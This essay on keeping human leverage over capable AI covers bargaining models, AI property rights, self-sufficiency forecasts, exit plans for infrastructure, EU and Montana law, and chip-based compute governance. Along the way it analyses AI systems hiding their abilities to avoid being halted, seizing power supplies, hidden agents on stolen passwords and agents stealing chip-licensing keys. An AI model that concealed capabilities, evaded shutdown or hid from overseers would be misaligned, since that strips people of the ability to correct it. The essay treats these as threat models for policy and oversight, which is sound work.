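Mohseni describes a less violent version, in which people can halt AI development before they lose the power to. They halt it whenever they expect later terms to be worse for them than the present ones, even if both sides could have gained by continuing. In a worked example, people halt needlessly in 65% of the later situations Mohseni tried if the AI has no care for them, and in 86% if its level of care is 0.8. The more caring AI gives people a better deal at the start, so they have more to lose. The needless halts disappear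 only when the AI's care is almost perfect.

People also have to know when to stop an AI. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to hide its abilities. In Mohseni's model, even an AI that cares about people hides its abilities if hiding has little downside and the AI values being allowed to continue. Discovering that an AI had hidden its abilities would then not show that it was hostile, but people would have lost the information they needed to decide whether to stop it.

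### Comparative advantage

The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could stay useful even to AI systems that are better than them at everything. His essay, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), relies on comparative advantage, the idea that it can make sense to hire someone less skilled than you if your own time is worth more elsewhere.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer still hires the accountant, because half an hour of her time is worth $500.

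Unlike the lawyer, AI systems can copy themselves, so they wouldn't run short of time, but they might run short of chips. An AI short of chips could pay people to look after its servers and save the chips for work it values more. Employing people would use few chips, since people don't need them to live.

The argument fails if AI systems run short of energy instead, because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. According to Mohseni, Smith makes a similar exception. American voters who oppose data centres because of their electricity bills already worry about a mild form of this competition.

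When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he stressed that he had called such jobs possible, not certain. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to the original essay, argues that the theory depends on simplifying assumptions that break down when AI is very capable.

Comparative advantage implies that people's work is worth something, but not that they can live on what it earns. Mohseni mentions the horses and mules of the United States. Most of them disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, although a horse could still pull a cart. If people add 5% to an AI's output, they have a comparative advantage, but an AI that doesn't care about them would give up at most 5% of the resources for their work, and in the example they need 20%. Competition between several AI systems to hire them could raise their share to 5%,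 but no higher.

### AI systems that leave people alone

Matthew Barnett, who has argued for giving AI systems more freedom, replies differently. According to Mohseni's summary, he argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them, and that people who want only a comfortable life would be cheap to satisfy in an economy that AI had made enormously rich.

Mohseni agrees with this for AI systems with limited goals. If an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from people, they lose nothing when it stops dealing with them. But an AI could take what people have without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy.

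People may also want to be able to correct an AI, which comfort doesn't provide. Suppose they value this control as much as consumption and would correct the AI half the time, and that the AI would otherwise achieve its goal completely. An AI that dictated the terms would then need care of at least 0.5 to accept correction. If people became better at oversight and corrected it nine times out of ten, the care required would rise to 0.64. So Barnett's argument seems to be a good reason to expect people to survive, but a weaker reason to expect them to keep any say.

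### Letting AI systems own computing

Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems a reason to stay peaceful whatever their goals are. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages it, as corporations can. Barnett (2024) wrote that an earlier version of their paper matched many of his own thoughts.

At present, the company that owns an AI can take whatever the AI earns, break any promise to it and delete it. Salib and Goldstein think that a capable AI with goals of its own would therefore have little to lose by resisting, and that people would have good reason to strike first. In their model, a side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so this is another prisoner's dilemma.

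Trade could change that because it can continue indefinitely. If each side earns 3 per deal, each will have earned more than 5,000 after 1,667 deals. A side that attacked would give up these earnings and any later ones.

This calculation ignores that people usually value later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that accounting for this would generally just mean more deals were needed, but it could also defeat the argument. If each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, all future deals together are worth only 3,000, and attacking is better. Trading is better if the reduction is less than 0.06% per deal. With one deal a day, that means discounting the future by less than about 20% a year, which seems achievable, but hardly anyone would be patient enough if there were only one deal a year.

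Even when trade is worth more than attacking, each side should still attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights would show that people intended to trade. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today, but both groups in those cities had something to sell. Mohseni objects that an AI that no longer needs people gains nothing from trading with them, and Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail at that point.

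People would have less leverage over AI systems that could own computing. An agent that could keep its earnings could legally rent the chips it ran on, so what is now a rogue deployment would become an ordinary purchase. Investigators could no longer assume that an AI running without an owner's permission had stolen its computing, and the original developer would lose the right to switch that copy off.

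But an AI with property would have something to lose, so courts could fine it. Salib and Goldstein consider this a major benefit, because fines can't deter an AI that owns nothing and expects people to delete it anyway.

An AI with property rights could also spend its earnings on robots and power stations until it no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein take this risk seriously but argue that an AI capable of this would probably attack people anyway if it had no rights, so at worst the rights would delay the conflict. This argument depends on conflict being almost certain without rights. If developers could have kept the AI under control, giving it property rights would have made people less safe. To limit the danger, they would not let AI systems freely improve or copy themselves, or keep their activities private.

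*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI systems should have an inalienable right to own their weights and the computing they need to exist. A court presumably couldn't take that computing away as a punishment, so people would give up one of their main ways to penalize AI systems.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds to the worry that AI rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. It argues that human rights often conflict and that courts' methods for resolving those conflicts could work here too. But court hearings can take months, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only days. In an emergency, people would probably have to switch the AI off before holding a hearing.

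The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that a law everyone accepts matters more than whether machines share human values. Under such a law, people could live off what they own, like pensioners. This is more plausible if AI systems need the law to protect them from each other, as *Against Coercion* predicts. If some AI systems took people's property, the others might worry about losing their own.

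But AI systems could agree on a law that protected only AI systems. Human societies have often protected the property of some groups and not others. Mohseni adds that once people have no leverage, somebody else has to enforce the law for them. If the enforcer is an AI, people depend on how much that AI cares about them.

### What AI still needs from people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people.

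Some of those people have knowledge that nobody has fully written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of specialists in Taiwan know details like which settings prevent a fault in one particular machine. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, since chip factories can't keep up with demand.

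Other work is hard to automate because it is spread across many places. Someone has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable or crawl under a floor to connect one, and a mine in Chile needs workers on site. Building data centres and repairing power lines involve many jobs like this. A machine may do 99% of such a job, but a person still has to be there for the rest.

Technicians who refused to replace failed parts in an AI cluster would need to hold out for years to have much effect. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on a cluster of 16,384 AI chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 200 times in 54 days. Even if each fault had permanently disabled a chip, the cluster would have lost less than a tenth of its chips in a year at that rate. Power station staff could stop the same cluster almost at once, but they might black out homes and hospitals too.

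Humanoid robots can't yet replace these workers. Companies make thousands or tens of thousands of these robots a year, but Cotra and Lee agree that they aren't very useful. Cotra thinks this is mostly because the software controlling them isn't good enough. Lee thinks their bodies are a problem too. A robot can dance, but it has trouble picking something up without crushing it, because its hands are much less sensitive to touch than a person's. Robots also use a lot of energy and break down often.

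Lee's caution comes partly from experience. He visited Starship, a company whose small delivery robots already worked well, and wrote that the robots seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere.

If companies made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled production every year, after a decade they would be making about 10 million a year and would have made about 20 million in total. That is close to the number of people Cotra thinks AI needs now. But if each robot lasted only a week, fewer than 200,000 would be working at any time. How long robots last may therefore matter as much as how many the factories can make.

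### Forecasts of self-sufficiency

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, asks whether AI systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely if all humans suddenly died. They would have to keep the power on, mine quartz, make it into chips, construct buildings to house them, and find new materials when the old sources ran out. The robots and factories for this work would already have to be in place, however clever the AI systems were.

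Cotra thinks AI might be self-sufficient within five years and is more likely than not to be by early 2036. She expects AI systems to become much more capable, and companies to automate physical work at the same time as software. She also assumes that regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once the technology was ready. She considers it possible that very capable AI systems would design microscopic machines that copy themselves, instead of relying on robots.

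Lee puts the chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Even after someone builds a robot with all the abilities of a person, he expects companies to need another 10 to 20 years to make enough reliable ones.

Cotra is probably right that financial incentives will bring automation to chip factories faster than they brought delivery robots to pavements. But her forecast also requires AI to take over thousands of obscure jobs that offer little profit, and 2036 seems early for that. The timing of her other route, through microscopic machines, is much harder to predict.

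People could lose most of their leverage well before AI is self-sufficient. Mohseni traces one possible path on which AI becomes steadily more capable and independent. On that path, exchange stops protecting people when AI is about 34% independent, because its bargaining power has grown by then. Its need for people could in principle protect them until it is about 67% independent.

AI systems might also need fewer skilled people long before they stop needing them altogether. Lee thinks an AI could direct workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. Such workers would need little knowledge, so they would be easy to replace with other people. Lee thinks AI systems would still need tens of millions of them. Cotra worries that if the number ever falls to a few thousand, an AI might find enough people willing to help it, or force enough people to.

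However, people might still have something to sell after AI becomes self-sufficient. An AI that could survive alone at half its usual output would count as self-sufficient, but its independence in Mohseni's model would be only 0.5. Independence would reach 1 only at a much later stage that Ajeya Cotra describes, when people would be "worse than useless" at any physical task.

Cotra would like someone to work out how many people AI systems need today and track how that number changes. The count should also record how easily others could replace these people. A few thousand engineers who alone could keep ASML's machines running would have a great deal of leverage if they or their governments acted together, while ten million interchangeable workers might have very little.

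## Rules for AI systems that run infrastructure

People keep some leverage over AI systems, and over the companies that supply them, as long as they can manage without those systems. Operators can preserve that ability, and governments can require them to. Most of the methods are ordinary engineering practices much older than AI agents, but the law requires few of them so far.

### Measures that keep delegation reversible

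| Measure | What it does to the exit cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what an agent may change without a person's approval | Keeps the system close to one that staff understand | People approve changes without reading them |
| A means of stopping the agents that doesn't depend on them | Limits the damage before the exit, but not the interruption after it | It needs a network or password system that the agents run |
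| A manual or simpler fallback | Shortens the interruption | It can't carry the current load |
| Trained staff | Reduce the cost of lost skill and lost understanding | They leave, or know only an older version of the system |
| Regular drills | Keep skills in use and reveal what an exit would cost | Staff practise only the easy cases |
| More than one supplier | Makes replacement cheaper | Both suppliers fail for the same reason |
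| A written exit plan | Saves time on working out who does what | Nobody has tried it |

People ask for an off switch more often than for anything else in the table, but an off switch alone makes it hardly any easier to stop depending on the system. The hospital director in the earlier example had this problem despite already having a working breaker.

Limits on permissions matter most for the few changes that could disable the other safeguards. An agent that can alter backups, edit logs or give itself new access could, even by accident, leave staff with no working version of the system to restore. Staff could reserve those changes for themselves and let agents do most other work freely.

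The means of stopping an AI system has to work even when other systems have failed. On 4 October 2021 a maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from each other and from the internet. Santosh Janardhan, who ran the company's infrastructure engineering, explained in *More Details About the October 4 Outage* that the separate emergency network had failed too. Engineers had to travel to the sites, where strict physical security slowed them down. Drills had taught them how to bring services back without overloading anything, but they had never practised losing the whole network. The outage lasted about six hours.

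Falling back to manual control can be much faster with simple equipment. In December 2015, hackers remotely opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power returned within about six hours. They could do this because the breakers could still be operated manually and the crews knew how.

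A second supplier makes it easier to change AI agents, but no easier to do without them. When the Pentagon replaced Claude, for example, it only changed suppliers.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The best-known legal rule on stopping AI is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Developers must build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, ignore or reverse their output, and bring them to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to be able to carry on without the system, which is most of the difficulty of giving one up.

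These duties have not begun. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for AI in critical infrastructure. They begin on 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component of products such as medical devices.

Systems in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A company could therefore avoid the duties by installing its agents in November 2027. Replacing the underlying model later might end the exemption, if that counts as a significant change.

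The duties are also narrow. According to McCann FitzGerald's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, AI in infrastructure is high-risk only under three conditions. It must be a "safety component", which means it directly protects people or the physical installation. It must help run digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. And a government must have formally designated the operator as a critical entity.

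The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples from the draft, in which AI that controls a cloud data centre's fire alarm is high-risk but AI that optimises the network or predicts its load isn't. By the same reasoning, agents that schedule jobs, manage passwords and rewrite software probably wouldn't be high-risk either, even if the site couldn't run without them. The hospital could lose effective control of its records without using a high-risk system under this heading.

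The line is drawn here because the act is mainly about harm to health, safety and rights, and a wider definition might cover every scheduling tool in Europe. But the line is not always clear. In the draft, AI that looks for anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about grid stability, but not if it finds them for a human operator to check, and a grid company might struggle to tell which kind it had bought.

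The Commission published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

### Exit plans for European banks

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) comes closer to requiring the whole set of measures, although it was not written mainly with AI in mind. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. These firms must plan an exit, and their contracts extend this duty to their technology suppliers.

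A firm needs an exit strategy for any outside computing service that supports a critical or important function, so that it can leave without disrupting its business, breaking rules or giving its clients worse service. In effect, the law limits how difficult it can be to leave a supplier. The firm must also identify alternatives, test its plan, and have a contract that requires the supplier to continue the service during a transition period. Before signing, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace.

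The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) sets more detailed rules. Firms must write an exit plan for each such contract, base it on realistic assumptions, and review and test it periodically. The plan must allow for the supplier suddenly ending the contract.

EU supervisors can inspect the suppliers they designate as critical to the financial system. If a supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the supervisors can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day until it complies. The fines can run for at most six months, for a maximum total of about 0.5% of a year's turnover. Supervisors can't impose these fines on a supplier merely for rejecting their recommendations.

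RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* reports a warning from Copla, a compliance vendor, that a bank may have the right to end a contract but be unable to leave in practice. Copla benefits from such worries, but this is the same distinction as the one between formal and effective control.

DORA would still let banks drift a long way into dependence on AI agents. A bank can satisfy the exit duty by planning to move from one company's agents to another's. It must keep enough skill to oversee the contract, but that takes much less skill than doing the work. If a bank downloads a model and runs its own agents, the exit duty doesn't cover them because there is no supplier to leave. DORA's general rules on continuity still apply.

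### Montana's missing fallback

Montana nearly required a tested fallback specifically for AI. The original version of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) covered critical infrastructure that an AI system controls wholly or partly. It would have required whoever used the AI to be able to disable its control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Each year, they would also have had to review and test a plan for running the facility without the AI.

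Legislators removed both duties before the governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025. The final version, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), only requires an operator to write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework. The operator can write it after the AI is running, or substitute a plan it has prepared for federal regulators. The act contains no penalty or deadline.

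The remaining duty applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", which the act does not define. The duty also excludes database, data storage, networking, web-hosting and cybersecurity technologies, which make up much of the software in a data centre.

The act's main purpose is to protect people's use of computers from government. State and local restrictions on lawful private computing must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-run infrastructure as an example of such an interest, but the final act instead lists requiring the operator to write a policy. The list isn't exhaustive, so a Montana city could still defend a shutdown rule in court, but with less support from the statute.

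### Advice from cyber agencies

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives more practical guidance on using AI in computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, published it, and the American agency CISA led the work.

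The agencies advise operators to keep a way of returning to manual control or conventional automation, and to decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they switch. Incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. They recommend involving a person whenever AI actively controls equipment, because problems can grow before anyone notices them. They also think large language models, the kind of AI behind today's agents, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

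Some of the advice applies before operators buy a product and would make it easier to stop using later. Operators should ask whether the product works without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud, and negotiate the right to switch off its AI features themselves. They should also log the AI's actions under its own identity so that investigators can tell them from an engineer's, which is difficult when agents use engineers' accounts.

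The agencies warn that staff may lose the manual skills they would need in an outage. They recommend training but don't propose a schedule of drills. The guidance is voluntary. It would cover a data centre's cooling and power controls but not the software that allocates machines, where AI agents have the most freedom.

### What companies promise

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the code would bar the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. The 37-page draft is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). THE Journal reported that Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training.

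If a model reliably accepted shutdown, people would not risk a struggle with it for control, but they would still face the disruption of doing without it. It is also hard to confirm that a model will accept shutdown when a great deal depends on it, because most of the evidence comes from tests.

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that companies should treat AI models like powerful employees, who can make mistakes or come under someone else's influence. He says the controls on what a model can access and do must therefore "sit outside the model", so that they don't rely on its cooperation. He accepts that models can check each other, but warns that a company may end up with one opaque system monitoring another.

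Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that Nadella also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. This is hard to do safely. If someone stops an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database, some records may be in both places and some in neither. Engineers can reduce the problem by making agents work in small steps that staff can undo, but this slows the agents down. Nadella's advice seems sound, although Microsoft sells software for managing identities and permissions and would profit if companies followed it.

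A company can easily overlook drift when it assesses risk. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks "loss of control", which it defines as a model's ability to undermine human control until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. The hospital's agents wouldn't meet this definition because they never undermined human control.

Outsiders can learn little about what other companies do. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged none, as did an estimated 62% of the 1,000 largest. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

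The study measured only what companies disclose, so a company may have an excellent fallback that it never mentions, or mention a risk and do nothing about it. The sample includes only companies listed on stock markets in December 2025, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of risks and the measures that address each one. They point out that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them report emissions. Requiring companies to publish the date and result of their last drill without AI might have a similar effect and would cost very little.

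### How one operator would fare

Suppose a regional cloud company in an EU country serves a hospital group, a bank and several thousand small firms, and uses one AI company's agents to schedule jobs, manage access and patch software.

Existing law would require little of this provider. The AI Act would probably apply to its fire alarm and little else. DORA requires the bank to have a plan for leaving the provider and a contract that obliges the provider to test contingency plans, but none of those plans has to involve running the site without AI.

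Now suppose the provider takes all seven precautions anyway. Staff approve any change to access rights, backups or the stop. A simple scheduler with fixed rules is ready to take over, and twelve engineers practise with it every quarter. A second AI company's agents already run a tenth of the site.

| What goes wrong | Would the measures catch it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A government orders the AI company to suspend its agents | Yes | The simple scheduler takes over while the second company's agents expand |
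| The agents install a faulty update on every machine | Mostly | Staff can restore the old version from backups the agents can't change |
| The AI company doubles its price | Mostly | The provider can credibly refuse |
| Both AI companies' agents share a flaw | Yes | The simple scheduler doesn't use AI |
| The load outgrows the fallback | Only with realistic drills | A drill on a few machines would still succeed |
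| The agents slowly corrupt records | Often not | The backups may contain the same errors |
| Hidden agents use stolen passwords | No | The stop covers only the agents that staff know about |
| Every provider in the region has to switch at once | Often not | They may rely on the same contractors and spare parts |

The essential load could outgrow the fallback without anyone making a mistake. Suppose the fallback, a simple scheduler, can handle 55% of what the site can do with agents, and essential services, such as hospital records and payments, need 30%. In an emergency the provider would suspend everything else. If the essential load grows by 15% a year while the site stays the same size, it reaches 52% after four years and 60% after five. The fallback would then be too small, even though the equipment still worked and the engineers had passed every drill. The law should therefore require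 operators to run the whole essential load on the fallback in a drill at least once a year.

Slow corruption is harder to detect. If the provider keeps backups for 90 days and an agent began miscopying drug doses 120 days ago, every backup contains errors. Restoring one would show that staff can restore a backup, but not that the doses in it are correct. To check the doses, staff would also have to compare a sample with records the agents never touched, such as paper prescriptions.

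A fallback rule is weakest against agents that hide. Staff can cancel the passwords of every agent on their list and see the site return to normal while unlisted agents keep working under an engineer's name. To find hidden agents, the provider needs to know what every machine is doing and why. A fallback still helps indirectly, because a provider that can run without agents for a week can shut them all out while it searches.

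These rules protect well against failures and suppliers, the threats best supported by evidence, but much less well against an opponent inside the system.

### Who pays for the fallback

The invented data-centre operator in an earlier example paid $10 million a year to keep its exit cost down. That would be 5% of revenue for a provider that earned $200 million, but trivial for Amazon. A strict rule could therefore drive small providers out of business and leave their customers dependent on a few very large ones, which would make the problem worse.

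Regulators could limit this by applying the duty only to essential services, or by letting small providers share a fallback site and a team of engineers. DORA already adjusts its requirements to a firm's size and risk. A shared team is cheaper because it can be sized on the assumption that providers rarely all need it at once, but it couldn't help them all if they did.

A provider that voluntarily pays for a fallback is at a disadvantage, as in the game between the two operators, but a legal duty would make its rivals pay for one too. Customers would then pay somewhat more. Whether the higher price is worth it depends on how likely one thinks a serious failure is, and it probably isn't worth it for a company that stores holiday photographs.

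### Approvals that are slow or empty

Requiring approval for every change would cause delays, which is a good argument against it, especially for urgent security repairs. Suppose the provider's agents propose 4,000 changes a week. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take 667 hours, or about seventeen people working full time. If only 1% of the changes affect access, backups or the shutdown mechanism, one person could spend an hour on each of those 40 changes in a working week.

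Some urgent changes will fall within that 1%. The provider could let agents grant emergency access that expires after a day unless a person renews it. Automatic expiry wouldn't suit every change, since a security repair that expired would reopen the vulnerability.

Critics of the AI Act doubt that human approval achieves much at any speed. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a specialist who complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is no evidence it works. Article 14 mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, but it only requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it, and people who know about a bias often still have it.

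Anthropic's experiment supports the critics, because testers approved most of the dangerous commands. Adding a second reviewer might not help much. Two reviewers who each refused 13.6% of such commands would together stop only about 25%, even if they judged independently. A reviewer who knows that a colleague will also check may take less care.

There is some evidence, though, since Claude's users often reject its plans for whole pieces of work. An operator could also test its reviewers by slipping a few dangerous requests into the queue each month and recording how many they refuse. If they refuse only one in seven, their approval offers little protection, and the operator should spend its money on automatic limits and better backups.

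### Competitors abroad

Some legislators fear that strict rules would help rival countries. The preamble to Montana's act mentions "retaining a competitive edge over adversarial nations". A company in a country without such rules could automate faster and charge less, and the country's government might gain a military advantage.

This worry is weaker for infrastructure than for most industries. A grid company can't move its grid, and a government can require the same fallback from any supplier that serves local hospitals, wherever its headquarters are. Similarly, under DORA, if EU supervisors designate a foreign supplier as critical, financial firms may keep using it only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months.

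But many customers don't need a local supplier. A film studio can render its special effects on whichever continent is cheapest, so a rule covering all cloud computing would drive some business to foreign data centres. This is another reason to limit the duty to essential services.

A fallback may also be a strategic advantage. In a conflict, an enemy would try to disable the agents that run a country's power and payments, or press their supplier to withdraw them. A country whose engineers had practised working without agents would be less vulnerable to either. Armies are the hardest case, because the side that waits for human approval may lose before it can use its fallback. But even an army can practise fighting without its AI, just as navies still teach officers to navigate by the stars in case satellite navigation fails.

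## Rules for who holds computing and how fast it grows

A tested fallback protects an operator whose supplier fails, but it doesn't prevent agents from running on unmonitored machines or limit how much computing one company or government can accumulate. Some proposals would therefore control who may hold large numbers of AI chips and how they may use them. Others would slow the improvement of the models that run on the chips.

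### Why computing can be governed

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for governing AI through computing. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can refuse to hand them over. Developers need data and algorithms too, but anyone can copy those easily, and a government can't recall a file that people have already downloaded. Large clusters of chips use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Their computing is easy to measure, since cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. Very few firms make the chips, so a rule that binds those firms affects almost everyone. In 2020, TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips and Samsung had the rest.

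These advantages are greatest for training. Suppose training a model takes 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and each H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling.

| Chips | Time to train the model | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 14 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |

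Hardly any company would wait eight years for a model, and a site that draws 140 megawatts is hard to hide. But running a finished model takes much less power. The 384 chips in the earlier estimate could run as many agents as used the message board in July, and they would draw about half a megawatt, as much as 450 American homes. Sastry and colleagues accept that regulators would find it extremely difficult to detect every computer running a copy of a model. Rules about computing can therefore help more with controlling who builds the most capable models than with finding agents that have already escaped.

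Training also takes less computing over time. If the number of operations needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, after four years 1,000 chips could train the same model in about five weeks. Sastry and colleagues expect the best models to keep needing the largest clusters, so regulators could still track the leading developers. But they would gradually lose track of developers a few years behind, whose models may still be dangerous.

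### The instruments

| Instrument | What it detects or prevents | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Register of large clusters | Large undeclared clusters | Technically simple, but the US reporting duty has ended |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Anonymous renting of many chips | Technically simple, but customers can split their orders |
| Location checks on chips | Smuggling | Nvidia has built optional software |
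| Licences that a regulator renews remotely | Use without permission | Unproven against owners who tamper with the chip |
| Limits on networking between chips | Joining chips into clusters large enough for training | Unproven |
| Caps on computing | Models or fleets of agents above a set size | Measurable, but no major government has set one |
| Emergency shutdown | Further harm, once officials know where the agents are | Physically possible, but rarely practised |

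The United States briefly had the beginnings of a register of large computing clusters. In 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told companies to report the location and total computing power of very large clusters (roughly 100,000 H100 chips or more). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and its entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, lists it as defunct. The European Union requires data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy use every year, but not which chips they contain.

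Sastry and colleagues suggest a register of chips. Makers and resellers would report each sale, and auditors could visit a buyer and ask to see a sample of its chips. If a company had secretly passed on 5% of its chips, an auditor who picked 60 serial numbers at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The register would miss chips sold before it began, and it would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services.

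Identity checks matter because developers do most of their training on rented chips. A cloud company would have to find out who a large customer is, as a bank does, and report unusually heavy use. This might also obstruct agents that try to rent their own machines, since models struggled with identity checks in AISI's tests. The checks would work less well on small orders. A cloud company would notice a customer renting 384 chips, which would cost almost $28,000 a day at $3 per chip per hour, but 24 accounts with sixteen chips each would look like ordinary start-ups.

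Checking what customers do with their chips is more intrusive, but it doesn't have to involve reading their data. Internet traffic can help show whether a cluster is serving users or training a model, because serving users requires constant traffic, while training mostly uses data stored on site. Sastry and colleagues also describe chips that keep encrypted logs, which a developer could later show an inspector to prove how much training it had done.

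A location check uses a chip's reply time to limit how far away it can be. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the round trip takes five thousandths, the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without stealing the key. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. A location check shows only that a chip is in the right country, so it wouldn't detect agents taking over the chip without moving it.

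Chips could also be built to work only with permission. In one design that Sastry and colleagues describe, each chip holds a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically, and the chip stops or slows down when the licence expires. Another design would let a chip exchange data quickly with an approved group of chips but only slowly with others, so nobody could join thousands of them to train a large model. This second design would do little about stolen copies of a model, which need only eight or sixteen chips each.

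In 2024 Sastry and colleagues described enforcement through chips as highly speculative, and it still seems to be. The cryptography exists, but nobody has publicly shown that it would withstand an owner who can spend months taking the chip apart. Sastry and colleagues also warn that criminals, or even misaligned AI systems, might seize the mechanism that disables the chips. A group of agents that stole the licensing keys could keep its own chips running and turn off everybody else's.

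### Caps and emergency shutdown

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes hard caps on the computing used to train a model and on the computing used to run it. The cap on running would limit how fast AI systems work as well as how capable they are. This addresses the problem in his example of the slow chief executive, because people could follow more of what slower agents did. He would enforce the caps by law and through security features in the chips, similar to those in modern phones.

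The operations used to train a model are easy to count but an imperfect guide to how dangerous it is. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than a thousandth of the computing in the example above. The 2023 executive order therefore set a much lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological data. People can also change a model cheaply after training. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200.

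Governments could slow the growth of computing without a fixed cap by keeping a reserve of chips, as some do with oil. In an example that Sastry and colleagues give, the reserve's managers review the evidence every six months. If they think AI is advancing too quickly, they release only half the chips that buyers ordered and hold the rest for at least another six months. They could meanwhile rent out the held chips for work that doesn't speed up AI. But chips soon become outdated, so the reserve would lose money by holding them. Its managers would also have a power that societies rarely give anyone, to decide how fast an entire industry can grow.

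The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked the US government to make "off-switches" mandatory. In a sense they already exist, because a cloud company can suspend an account and a utility can disconnect a building. When officials stopped two Anthropic models in June 2026, they used export rules because they had no law for that purpose. A 2025 Texas law requires utilities to be able to reduce the power supplied to new sites that draw 75 megawatts or more when the grid is short of power. But most data centres have generators, so they might keep running until the fuel ran out.

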